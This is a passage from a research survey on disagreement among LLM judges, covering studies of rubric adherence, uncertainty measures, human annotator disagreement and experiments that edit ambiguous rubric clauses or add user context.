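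On summaries of news articles, 9 of the 28 combinations of judge and criterion met both requirements, compared with only 2 of 35 on dialogue. GPT-4o passed on the relevance of summaries but failed on their coherence, so a judge that is robust on one criterion may not be on another. When judges rated whether a dialogue response was understandable, real differences accounted for between 34% and 53% of the variance for each of the seven judges. The share may be this low because the criterion allowed only a yes or a no, which gives little information.

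Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested the effect of language. Six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it was safe and whether it explained its decision. The English set had 300 responses to requests for regulated advice or automated decisions (such as estimating a credit score) and 56 responses to requests about violence, crime and similar harms. The team then translated everything into five other languages.

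On the advice requests, each judge was fairly consistent about whether a response explained its advice, with alphas between 0.63 and 0.97 across the six languages. The alphas were only 0.24 to 0.47 across ten English rewrites of each response. But some rewrites were shorter or made the conclusion less explicit, so they may have removed the explanation, and a judge would then have been right to change its verdict.

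### Different judges

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared the six judges with one another. The figures below are for the English responses.

| Requests | Criterion | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and decisions | Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| Advice and decisions | Explanation | 77.1% | 0.54 |
| Advice and decisions | Safety | 73.8% | −0.04 |
| Violence and crime | Refusal | 95.5% | 0.90 |
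| Violence and crime | Safety | 92.0% | 0.60 |

Refusal on the advice requests has the highest raw agreement in the table but one of the lowest alphas. The model hardly ever refused these requests, so nearly every verdict was "no" and a handful of responses determined alpha. The low alpha doesn't mean the judges were confused. The safety result is more worrying because the judges disagreed on about a quarter of verdicts, and their agreement was no better than chance. Each judge gave the same safety verdict across languages 80% to 100% of the time, so much of this disagreement seems to be stable.

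One clear cause of the disagreement is that the rubric's question, "Is the response safe?", set no standard for safety, so each judge used its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice responses as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, while the other judges generally accepted them. The users' requests themselves may have been clear.

### Stable disagreement without ambiguity

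Judges can also disagree because they don't follow the rubric. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare responses to 500 difficult questions. Each judge rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict. The five ratings left 26.2% of the variance in the overall verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and between 87.4% and 90.5% for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with reasoning switched off. With reasoning switched on, the DeepSeek figure fell to 70.8%.

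These percentages probably overstate how far the judges strayed. The prompt told each judge to consider how much each criterion should count for the subject, but the analysis used one formula for all the questions. A judge that gave more weight to correctness in mathematics and to style in fiction would have followed its instructions and still left some variance unexplained. Random variation in the verdicts also counts as unexplained. But these effects seem unlikely to account for a figure near 90%.

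A judge may also keep to its own standard when the prompt supplies a different one. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges changed definitions of safety. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. Another counted every mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, including neutral information. On 779 prompts in four languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average. The judges were about as accurate with the ordinary definition as with none.

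The judges seemed to understand the definitions. When Alloula and colleagues kept the same rules but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the labels 1 and 2, the judges adapted more than twice as well. So if a test clarifies an instruction and the scores stay the same, the instruction may have been clear from the start, or the judge may have ignored the clarification.

A third cause of disagreement is that judges prioritize different qualities. When two judges in Cao and colleagues' study chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans because they disagreed about whether specificity or insight mattered more. All 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 whose verdicts on insight were the same in both presentation orders found plan A more insightful.

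Cao and colleagues estimated these priorities by fitting weights to the attributes to predict each judge's overall choices. Each judge's weights were stable, with split-half reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99, but they differed between judges. For example, one Gemma model gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while a later one put following instructions above correctness. Such differences recur over thousands of unrelated instructions, so they resemble the differing tastes in length in case C of the earlier example. But they can have more effect when an instruction is underspecified. The disagreement over the workout plans would have been settled if the user had asked for the most specific one.

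Different priorities don't explain all of the disagreement between judges. Agreement was much lower on some of the attributes that most influenced the overall choice. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time. At least some of that disagreement must come from mistakes.

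### Agreement between similar judges

If judges have similar habits, their agreement is weak evidence that an instruction is clear. Suppose an instruction has two readings and nine judges each choose one independently. If each judge is equally likely to choose either reading, all nine will agree only 0.4% of the time. If each judge has a 90% chance of choosing the more familiar reading, all nine will agree 39% of the time. A filter that treats unanimity as a sign of clarity would then pass many ambiguous instructions.

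The two panels described earlier are still the most direct evidence that judges share errors, but other studies suggest some reasons why. In *JudgeProfile*, the attribute weights had an average correlation of 0.61 between judges, so they differed but were far from independent. Feuer and colleagues found that all four of their judges blurred the five criteria together in much the same way. A response that scored well on one criterion tended to score well on the rest.

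Shared training standards probably matter too. Alloula and colleagues note that the safety policies of the leading AI companies share many elements. If several judges apply that shared standard when a prompt asks for a different one, they will tend to make the same mistakes on the same prompts, and their agreement would show only that they had ignored the prompt in the same way.

### What remains after the reruns

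The variance across repeated runs of the same judge gives a rough lower bound on judge noise. It includes the judge's randomness but leaves out position bias, fixed priors and any other fault that recurs on every run. The bound is only approximate because the judge may sometimes interpret an ambiguous instruction differently from one run to the next, as the drifting weights in the travel plans suggest.

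Rerun noise can be very low even when judges disagree a good deal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost perfectly consistent with itself, yet alpha between Haiku and a second judge was only 0.627, a gap that more reruns of Haiku could not have explained. If a developer subtracts the rerun variance from the total and calls the remainder ambiguity, that remainder will also include Haiku's strictness about regulated advice, DeepSeek's departures from its rubric and one Gemma model's tendency to favor empathy over correctness.

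## Comparisons with human disagreement and known ambiguity

To explain disagreement that persists when the judges are rerun, researchers need a standard from outside the panel. They have tried dice with known odds, items labelled by many people, and questions with a necessary detail deliberately removed.

### Dice with known odds

Lail needed cases with known answers to check whether his method can separate a judge's ignorance from real disagreement among experts. Nobody knows exactly how a pool of experts would split, so his first test uses 500 three-sided dice instead. Each roll represents one expert's label. A fair die represents a pool split equally among three verdicts, and a heavily loaded die represents a near-consensus.

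The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would fall. A quarter of the descriptions gave no information, another quarter gave only a weak hint, and the rest gave more information about the odds. Lail then revealed between 0 and 10 real rolls per die.

Lail uses "trust" to mean the number of labels that a judge's prediction is worth. Suppose the judge predicts that 60% of experts would choose verdict A, 30% B and 10% C, and the trust is 5. The prediction counts as 3 labels for A, 1.5 for B and 0.5 for C. If one real expert then votes for A and four vote for B, the totals become 4, 5.5 and 0.5, and the estimate shifts to 40%, 55% and 5%.

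A regression sets the trust for each item:

log(trust) = β₀ + β₁ × feature 1 + β₂ × feature 2 + …

The regression's features include the judge's stated confidence, how much its prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, the number of labels so far, and the item's similarity to items that already have labels. For the dice, Lail added the type of description. The regression is fitted by choosing the coefficients that make the collected labels most probable, so it requires only ordinary labels, not the true odds. If the labels for one kind of item are consistently far from the judge's predictions, the regression assigns low trust to the judge on that kind of item.

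Trust plus the number of real labels gives the total evidence, N, and this is what separates the two uncertainties:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + ignorance of how they divide

expected disagreement = ψ(N + 1) − Σ mⱼ ψ(aⱼ + 1)

Here aⱼ is the evidence for verdict j, mⱼ is its share of the total, and ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. In the example, the total uncertainty is the entropy of 40%, 55% and 5%, or 1.22 bits. With evidence equivalent to 10 labels, 1.10 bits are disagreement and 0.12 are ignorance. With the same percentages and evidence equivalent to 100 labels, ignorance falls to 0.01 bits. The entropy is 1.22 bits in both cases, so it doesn't show whether a judge has strong evidence that the experts are divided or little evidence either way.

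Because the dice had known odds, Lail could check each estimate against the truth. The figures below are rank correlations.

| Estimate | With true disagreement | With true error |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among experts | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Ignorance | 0.08 | 0.66 |

Each estimate follows its own target and not the other one, although a value of 0.45 indicates only a loose match with disagreement. Total uncertainty also did fairly well at finding errors, with a correlation of 0.57. When this judge had no information, it predicted equal odds, which have the highest possible entropy.

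The judge's stated confidence was a misleading guide to the accuracy of the predictions. Confidence averaged 90.9 out of 100 when the description gave no information and 0.4 when it gave a weak hint, though the predictions were about equally wrong in both cases. When the description revealed nearly everything, the predictions were almost perfect, but confidence averaged 14.8.

Rewording the prompt also failed to reveal that the judge lacked information. For dice it had no information about, its predicted probabilities had a standard deviation of only 0.0002 across three wordings, the lowest of any group. A developer who took stable predictions as a sign of knowledge would have trusted the judge most on these dice.

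### One hundred labels for each sentence pair

In Lail's second test, the judge predicted how human annotators had divided on 3,113 sentence pairs from the ChaosNLI dataset. For each pair, 100 annotators had decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lail used half of each pair's labels to fit the model and the other half to evaluate it.

He measured error on a scale from 0 to 2 by adding up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. Two halves of the same 100 labels differ by 0.158 on average, so no prediction could be expected to do much better. The judge's average error was 0.458, yet its stated confidence averaged 90.3. The entropy of its predictions had a correlation of only 0.11 with its error.

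The practical test was to choose a tenth of the pairs for further labelling and see how much error the new labels removed.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, which did no better than chance. But it did not clearly beat simply choosing the pairs with the fewest labels (difference 0.7, 95% interval −6.3 to 7.1).

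The tie follows from how the method adds up evidence. The regression gave nearly every prediction a trust of about 5, probably because the judge was about equally familiar with all these short sentence pairs, so a pair with no labels had total evidence of about 5 and a pair with ten labels had about 15. Only the label count varied much, so ranking by ignorance was nearly the same as counting labels, which doesn't require a judge.

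The 83% figure also warrants some caution because it comes from a comparison Lail hadn't planned. His planned rule ranked pairs by the expected benefit of one more label. It removed 12.7 units of error, but its advantage over entropy was inconclusive, with an interval from −2.2 to 9.4.

Lail aims to send experts the items on which the judge lacks knowledge, not those on which experts really disagree, so even a better result would not have identified ambiguous instructions. A developer looking for ambiguity would want the disagreement estimate instead, but Lail checked that estimate against known disagreement only in simulations and on the dice.

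### When judges agree with each other but not with people

*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement more directly, to filter rubrics. It scores each criterion in a rubric on measurability, which is how often a panel of judges agrees about that criterion.

An earlier method kept a criterion only if the judges agreed on every response, a test that gets harder to pass as the number of responses grows. If three judges each err independently 4.5% of the time, even a perfectly clear criterion has about a 25% chance of passing with ten responses and a 0.4% chance with forty.

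Chen and colleagues use a Beta–Bernoulli model instead. It starts from the assumption that every rate of agreement is equally likely, then updates on each response:

measurability = (1 + responses with unanimous verdicts) / (2 + all responses)

A criterion with unanimous verdicts on nine of ten responses scores 10/12, or 0.83, and passes a threshold of 0.80. A criterion with a unanimous verdict on its only response scores 2/3, or 0.67, and fails because one response is too little evidence.

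The method needs at least three judges. With two, unanimity is just agreement between the pair, so the score adds no independent information about the criterion, and there is no majority to follow when the judges disagree. Filtering brought no additional gain on the two datasets where Chen and colleagues had only two judges.

With three or more judges, the majority verdict was compared with a reference verdict before and after filtering at 0.80. Kappa measures agreement, and the last column shows the correlation between a criterion's measurability and its agreement with the reference.

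| Tasks | Source of the reference | Kappa before | Kappa after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions | Language model | 0.851 | 0.971 | 0.589 |
| Financial evidence | Language model | 0.883 | 0.973 | 0.558 |
| Legal work | People | 0.604 | 0.743 | 0.127 |

Only the legal tasks, from the JudgmentBench dataset, compare the judges with people. The two financial sets are parts of a single benchmark, and their reference verdicts came from a language model. Their correlations of 0.589 and 0.558 therefore show that agreement within a panel predicts agreement with another model. On the legal tasks the correlation is 0.127, so measurability accounts for less than 2% of the variance in the judges' agreement with people.

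The rise from 0.604 to 0.743 is still useful, but the higher figure applies to a smaller and perhaps easier set of criteria. On the financial tasks, the filter removed more than half of the criteria. On the legal tasks, the judges also decided that a criterion was met more often than people did (55.6% to 62.9% of the time, against 47.1%), so the panel could be unanimous and still too generous.

### Questions that divide people

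If disagreement among people made judges uncertain, a developer could use that uncertainty to find disputed questions. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models on about 900 questions about moral dilemmas, matters of taste, politics and unsettled science, each with two defensible answers. Where the source included a suitable range of human answers, the team generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% support.

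Each model first answered the questions directly, with the option of calling them debatable. It then judged two short texts that another copy of the same model had written, one for each side. In one version, the judge compared the texts and could declare a tie. In the other, it scored each text separately on a scale from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as a tie.

When judges compared the texts side by side, every model was less neutral than when answering directly. When judges scored the texts separately, the models were less neutral on controversial questions, matters of taste and unsolved problems, but more neutral on questions about which explanation best fits a short story.

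This comparison isn't an entirely fair test of the judges. They were prompted to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, so a judge could recognise a question as debatable and still prefer the better text. Radharapu and colleagues noticed that judges often declared ties when both sides were well argued. A tie might therefore reflect the equal quality of the texts and be weak evidence about whether the judge recognised the dispute.

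For three kinds of question, the team could compare the judges' verdicts with the distribution of human answers. Judges that took one side more consistently matched people less well. This is partly arithmetic, because a judge that always takes the same side is as far as possible from an even split of human answers, whichever side it takes. The result is still a problem for anyone who relies on reruns to detect ambiguity, since such a judge has low rerun variance even on a question that sharply divides people.

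The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current judges may behave differently. Many of the questions are also disputed rather than ambiguous. "Are there parallel universes?" is clear, but nobody knows the answer. Low variance on such a question fails to reflect human opinion, but it is only indirect evidence about how judges handle unclear instructions.

### Questions made ambiguous on purpose

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, constructed ambiguous questions instead of inferring ambiguity from disagreement. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single correct answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepts any of several answers. The third leaves out a necessary detail, usually by replacing a specific name with a vague expression. Human annotators checked that this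 third question couldn't be answered without clarification.

The team applied 16 uncertainty measures to answers from five models. A good measure should assign high uncertainty to wrong answers and to answers that ignore a missing detail. To test this, the team removed the most uncertain answers first, up to 75% of the total, and tracked the quality of the rest. A score of 1 means the measure ordered the answers perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

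| Measure | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. Semantic density measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of the other samples, giving more weight to the probable samples. These and all the other measures became less reliable when the questions had several correct answers or lacked a detail.

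When a question has several correct answers, a model's measured uncertainty is misleadingly high. If a model knows eight desert animals and names each with a probability of 1/8, its uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, even though every answer is right. Ambiguous questions have the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their measured uncertainty was lower than on clear questions they answered incorrectly.

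A filter based on the spread of answers would therefore tend to flag open-ended requests and miss ambiguous ones. Open-ended requests far outnumbered ambiguous ones in the sample from Malaviya and colleagues, so the filter would discard a lot of useful data.

Goloburda and colleagues tested models that answer questions, not judges that score answers, and only one of the two failures seems likely to carry over to judges. A judge could give full marks to any of the eight desert animals, so its scores needn't vary just because a question has several correct answers. But a judge that settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous request would probably score responses as consistently as the models answered. The study also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and might notice a missing detail more often.

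### Why people disagree

Human disagreement is a convenient standard because many datasets contain it, but people also disagree for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) includes a manual review of 100 cases from each of two datasets in which annotators preferred different responses. The causes included length, format, personal taste and whether the model should have refused. In other cases, the responses suited users with different backgrounds and goals. A sentence about the user might settle those disagreements, but it would do little to settle one about bullet points.

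The way researchers ask for a rating also affects how much disagreement they find. A person who considers two ratings reasonable usually has to choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study items for which the rating criteria allow more than one valid interpretation. An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), expresses the problem as a product of matrices:

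observed choices = F × E × ratings that people consider reasonable

The matrix E describes careless errors, and F describes how people choose when more than one rating seems reasonable to them. To see how much F can matter, suppose 100 people must say whether a comment is toxic, and nobody makes a careless error.

| What people consider reasonable | How they choose | Observed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
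| 50 only "toxic", 50 only "not toxic" | No choice needed | 50 toxic, 50 not |
| All 100 accept either verdict | At random | 50 toxic, 50 not |
| All 100 accept either verdict | "Not toxic" 95% of the time | 5 toxic, 95 not |

A person can hold one of three opinions (only toxic, only not toxic, or either), but the data contain a single number, the share of people who chose "toxic". Collecting more forced choices can't show how many people hold each opinion. In the last row, a judge that predicted a near-consensus would match the labels but miss that everybody considered both verdicts reasonable.

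As a remedy, Guerdan and colleagues study having people mark every rating they consider reasonable. The choice of method can change which judge a developer selects. In a test from the earlier version of their paper, five commercial models rated text for toxicity. The judge selected by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for items with more than one reasonable rating.

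Annotators' errors and expertise also complicate the use of human disagreement as a standard for ambiguity. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether a response met a rubric criterion. When physicians judged the same response against the same criterion, they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%.

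The remaining 81.8% was either specific to the case or random. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate the two. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists repeated their own earlier diagnosis of atypia, a type of abnormal cell growth, only 53% of the time. If physicians grading chatbots are similar, much of their disagreement comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

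Physicians were not detectably more likely to disagree when a case fell outside their specialty. However, Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded, so the analysis could easily have missed an effect.

The study's most useful result for this subject relies on labels that physicians assigned by group decision, separately from the verdicts. The labels divide prompts into those with no uncertainty, those where the medicine itself is unsettled, and those with missing context or ambiguous wording.

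| Type of prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Unsettled medicine only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians disagreed about a response were 2.55 times as high when the prompt was unclear, but no different when the medical evidence was mixed. Physicians may find it easy to agree that a response should admit uncertainty when the evidence is mixed. But when the prompt leaves out the patient's age or symptoms, they have to guess what a good response would assume.

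This is better evidence that unclear instructions are linked to disagreement than any of the comparisons with judges, but it isn't an experiment. Prompts with missing context might also have criteria that are harder to apply. The highest rate of disagreement, 30.0%, was on criteria about whether the response sought more context. Judges that settle on one interpretation might not disagree on the prompts that divide physicians.

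Even among physicians, disagreement would be a poor way to filter out unclear prompts. The prompt categories explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The rates in the table imply that about 59% of the cases with disagreement came from unclear prompts, compared with 40% of all cases. A developer who discarded every case with disagreement would therefore discard many clear prompts and still keep 72% of the cases with unclear ones. More physicians per case would help, since 94.1% of cases had only two, and two physicians drawn from an evenly divided pool will agree half the time.

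## Experiments that clarify the text and judge again

Physicians disagreed roughly twice as often when a prompt was unclear, but unclear prompts may also be harder to grade for other reasons. The editing test described earlier can rule those reasons out if resolving the ambiguity reduces disagreement more than an equally large edit elsewhere in the text does.

### Why an edit needs a control

An edit that clarifies a sentence usually changes other things too. It may add an example or break a difficult task into easier steps, and either could raise agreement among judges even if the sentence was already clear.

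*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) shows how large these side effects can be. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored student essays and answered yes-or-no questions about whether a response had followed each part of an instruction. The team asked all the questions in one call, in separate calls, or in separate calls with added context (where available) and three examples with known scores. It measured agreement with human scores by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties.

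| Task | Judge | One call | Separate calls | Separate calls with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice in essays | GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Word choice in essays | Llama | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Following instructions | GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Following instructions | Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Asking the same questions in separate calls produced by far the largest gains in the table, though it left their wording unchanged. When the judges answered all the questions together, they were heavily biased towards "yes". The examples and context helped GPT-4o with the essays but made Llama slightly worse. Huynh and colleagues measured agreement between judges and people, so their results don't show how much such changes affect agreement between judges. They do show that a rise in agreement after an edit is weak evidence that the original text was ambiguous.

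Chance can also make an edit look effective. Suppose a developer has judges score a few dozen responses, then edits the sentences that divided them most. Some of those sentences will have divided the judges by chance, and would divide them less on new responses even without an edit. The developer should therefore score new responses under both the old and the new text.

A matched control deals with the general benefits of editing. The same editor, with the same instructions, edits an equal number of sentences that were not selected for disagreement:

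effect of targeting = agreement after editing disputed sentences − agreement after editing other sentences

### Editing the clauses that divide judges

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran this comparison on rubrics. Their panel of three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5), GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 400 news summaries from SummEval, 1,000 items from HealthBench and 360 dialogue responses from USR. All three datasets include human ratings, which Han and Kim used only to evaluate the results.

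Claude Opus 5.5 acted as editor and split the SummEval and USR rubrics into separate clauses, which made 75 clauses with HealthBench's 34 existing criteria. The five judges then marked each clause pass or fail for about a fifth of the items. Han and Kim ranked the clauses by the share of judge pairs that disagreed. Five judges form ten pairs, so four pairs disagree in a 4–1 split and six in a 3–2 split. For each quality being scored, Han and Kim selected the clauses with the most disagreement, up to half of the clauses and never more than five. They selected 6 of 14 clauses on SummEval, 12 of 27 on USR and 5 of 34 on HealthBench.

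The editor saw each selected clause, the responses that had divided the judges, and the judges' reasons, then rewrote the clause once. If some responses had passed unanimously and others had failed unanimously, the new clause also included up to two pairs of these responses as examples. For the control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of randomly chosen unselected clauses under the same rules.

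The judges scored the remaining items under these two rubrics, the original, and three other versions, which took 129,770 requests. Before scoring began, Han and Kim recorded their hypotheses and decided to count a change in alpha (agreement beyond chance) as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. The table shows how alpha changed after the disputed clauses were edited, with intervals in brackets.

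| Dataset | Alpha, compared with original | Alpha, compared with control | Agreement with people, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | 0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | 0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | 0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | 0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | 0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

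On SummEval, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, still just below the conventional minimum of 0.667. In the control, it was 0.572. Examples can't explain the difference, because more control clauses than disputed clauses received them (16 of 23 versus 12 of 23 across the three datasets).

A drop in rerun noise also explains little of the gain, so the judges seem to have moved towards each other. Averaged over the five judges, two runs of the same judge gave different scores 10.4% of the time under the original SummEval rubric and 9.7% under the edited one. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet became less consistent between runs.

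Average kappa rose by 0.076 among the three small judges from different providers and by 0.050 among the three Claude judges, so the Claude editor's clauses do not seem to have helped mainly Claude judges agree. This comparison is rough because Claude Haiku belongs to both groups.

One weakness of the control is that most of its clauses had caused less disagreement to begin with, so they had less room to improve. Some clauses may also have caused disagreement because they were hard to apply, and an edit that made them easier to apply would raise agreement too. The result therefore shows that disagreement is a useful guide to which clauses to edit, but it doesn't prove that those clauses were ambiguous. A stricter control would reword the disputed clauses at the same length without settling their meaning. The study's closest version had the editor rewrite the whole rubric without seeing any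 disagreements. Its alpha was 0.570, so rewording alone probably isn't enough.

Neither HealthBench nor USR met the criterion for an effect. On HealthBench, the five edited criteria had no suitable examples and applied to only 120 of the 799 items scored, so a rise of 0.05 overall would have required a rise of roughly 0.33 on those items. On USR, the judges already agreed fairly well on several of the six qualities. Han and Kim couldn't tell whether these factors explained the results.

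A badly worded clause can also fail to produce disagreement. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response doesn't ask the user follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku correctly explained that a response made up only of questions should fail, then marked the criterion as met, apparently because of the double negative. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict, and the selection rule did not pick this criterion for editing.

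The study changed the rubrics but not the users' requests, such as a request to summarise an article, so the disagreement that the edits removed came from the rubrics. This supports using disagreement to repair rubrics, but it doesn't show that disagreement identifies ambiguous instructions.

### Consensus without accuracy

After the rubric edits, the judges agreed more with each other on SummEval but not detectably more with the experts. Tau between the panel's average score and the experts' was 0.501 under the original rubric and 0.494 after the edits. The interval is consistent with a small gain or a somewhat larger loss, and Han and Kim did not run a test that could establish no change.

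Their explanation is that disagreement can show that a clause has several readings, but not which one the human raters meant. Suppose a clause asks whether a summary "covers the important points". Three judges take this to mean the main events, and two take it to mean everything a reader would need to act on. The editor rewrites the clause to specify the main events, and all five judges then agree. If the human raters meant the other reading, the two judges who were right are now wrong too. An editor who has to guess will sometimes improve accuracy and sometimes reduce it, so agreement between judges could rise a good deal while average accuracy hardly changes.

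On all three datasets, the control edits gave slightly better agreement with people than the edits to disputed clauses did, by 0.022 on SummEval, 0.007 on HealthBench and 0.012 on USR, but all three intervals included zero. This evidence is too weak to show that targeted edits do harm. Still, a developer who chose the SummEval rubric with the highest alpha would not have chosen the one whose scores best matched the experts'.

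The type of rubric probably matters too. *Agreement Without Alignment* cites *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) as evidence that judges can agree with one another about as well as people do while agreeing much less with people. On a set of questions about culture, however, that gap varied with what the judges were scoring, even though the judges, people and items were the same. Agreement between judges and people was 88% of the agreement among people for overall task quality, but 58% and 66% for two more subjective qualities.

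Information from people seems to help judges choose the right reading. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), four judges from OpenAI and Google assessed how well AI agents had protected private information. When the judges also saw people's annotations of other responses to the same prompt, agreement rose between every pair of judges, and their verdicts moved closer to reference labels. The researchers wrote those labels themselves, for only 30 items, so the accuracy result is tentative. Unlike Han and Kim's edits, the annotations give evidence of what people want. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, then using a few human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

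### Adding what the user left out

An earlier experiment by Malaviya and colleagues edited the user's request instead. They had language models write follow-up questions, each with several possible answers, for the 1,881 underspecified queries described above. For example, the query "Is coffee good for you?" might get the question "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes." The queries had about nine follow-up questions on average, and GPT-4o picked one answer to each question so that the answers gave a consistent picture of the user.

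Evaluators compared pairs of responses with or without this context. In one version of the experiment, the models that wrote the responses never saw the context, so the same responses were judged with and without it, making this a fair test of how context affects judging. Five language models judged every query, and three people judged each of 100 queries per pair of models. Agreement is the average share of evaluators who chose the majority's verdict.

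| Responses compared | Judges, no context | Judges, context | People, no context | People, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 78.3% | 70.7% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 74.6% | 66.0% | 71.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 73.2% | 81.0% | 71.3% | 74.0% |

The judges' gains of 8 to 11 points were statistically significant, but the people's gains of 3 to 5 points were not. Without context, the judges' agreement was probably not far above chance for two of the three pairs. Five judges who each tossed a coin would score 68.8% on this measure, and the option to declare a tie would lower that somewhat.

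The experiment had no matched control, such as nine questions and answers that were irrelevant to the query. Context gives a judge a checklist, and judges might agree more just because counting satisfied conditions is easier than weighing a whole response. People agreed 79% to 82% of the time when the two responses satisfied different numbers of conditions, which fits this explanation. But the checklist also tells judges what the user cares about, which an underspecified query leaves out, so some of this effect is the one the experiment was meant to find. With context, evaluators also referred to style and other surface features less often, by 5 to 7 percentage points.

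Agreement rose among both people and judges when they had context, but the two groups did not always come to favour the same model. The next table gives the percentage of queries each model won, in the order named. The rest were ties.

| Responses compared | Judges, no context | Judges, context | People, no context | People, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39–53 | 54–46 | 40–49 | 41–51 |
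| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 47–47 | 45–55 | 59–38 | 46–36 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 55–39 | 47–53 | 39–54 | 37–50 |

Context changed the judges' favourite from Gemini to GPT-4o, while people still preferred Gemini. It also gave Llama a clear lead among the judges, although people still preferred Claude. The judges moved to the same side as people only on the last pair. People saw far fewer queries than the judges, so these totals are a poor measure of accuracy. Still, agreement between judges again rose sharply without the judges clearly moving towards people's preferences.

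The context was also partly a guess. GPT-4o chose the answers from a list of plausible ones, and the people who sent the queries never confirmed them.

### Comparing answers under different clarifications

In 2023, Hou and colleagues used several clarifications of the same question instead of choosing one. They added each clarification to the question separately and measured how much the model's answers differed between versions. For most tests, GPT-3.5 gave ten answers to each version, and a language model grouped answers with the same meaning.

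They tested whether this measure could separate ambiguous questions from clear ones. The results are AUROC values, the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one; random guessing would give 50%. AmbigQA contains factual questions, and AmbigInst, which the team built for the purpose, contains ambiguous instructions with about 15 inputs each.

| Measure | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
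|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers to the original text | 54.9% | 66.0% |
| Differences between model-written clarifications | 71.7% | 81.3% |
| Differences between the datasets' own clarifications | 89.8% | 96.7% |

The spread of answers to the original AmbigQA questions was barely better than guessing at detecting ambiguity, but comparing clarified versions worked much better. The quality of the clarifications mattered most. The method did worse with model-written clarifications on AmbigQA because many of the dataset's ambiguities are subtle, and some are apparent only after reading one or two Wikipedia articles.

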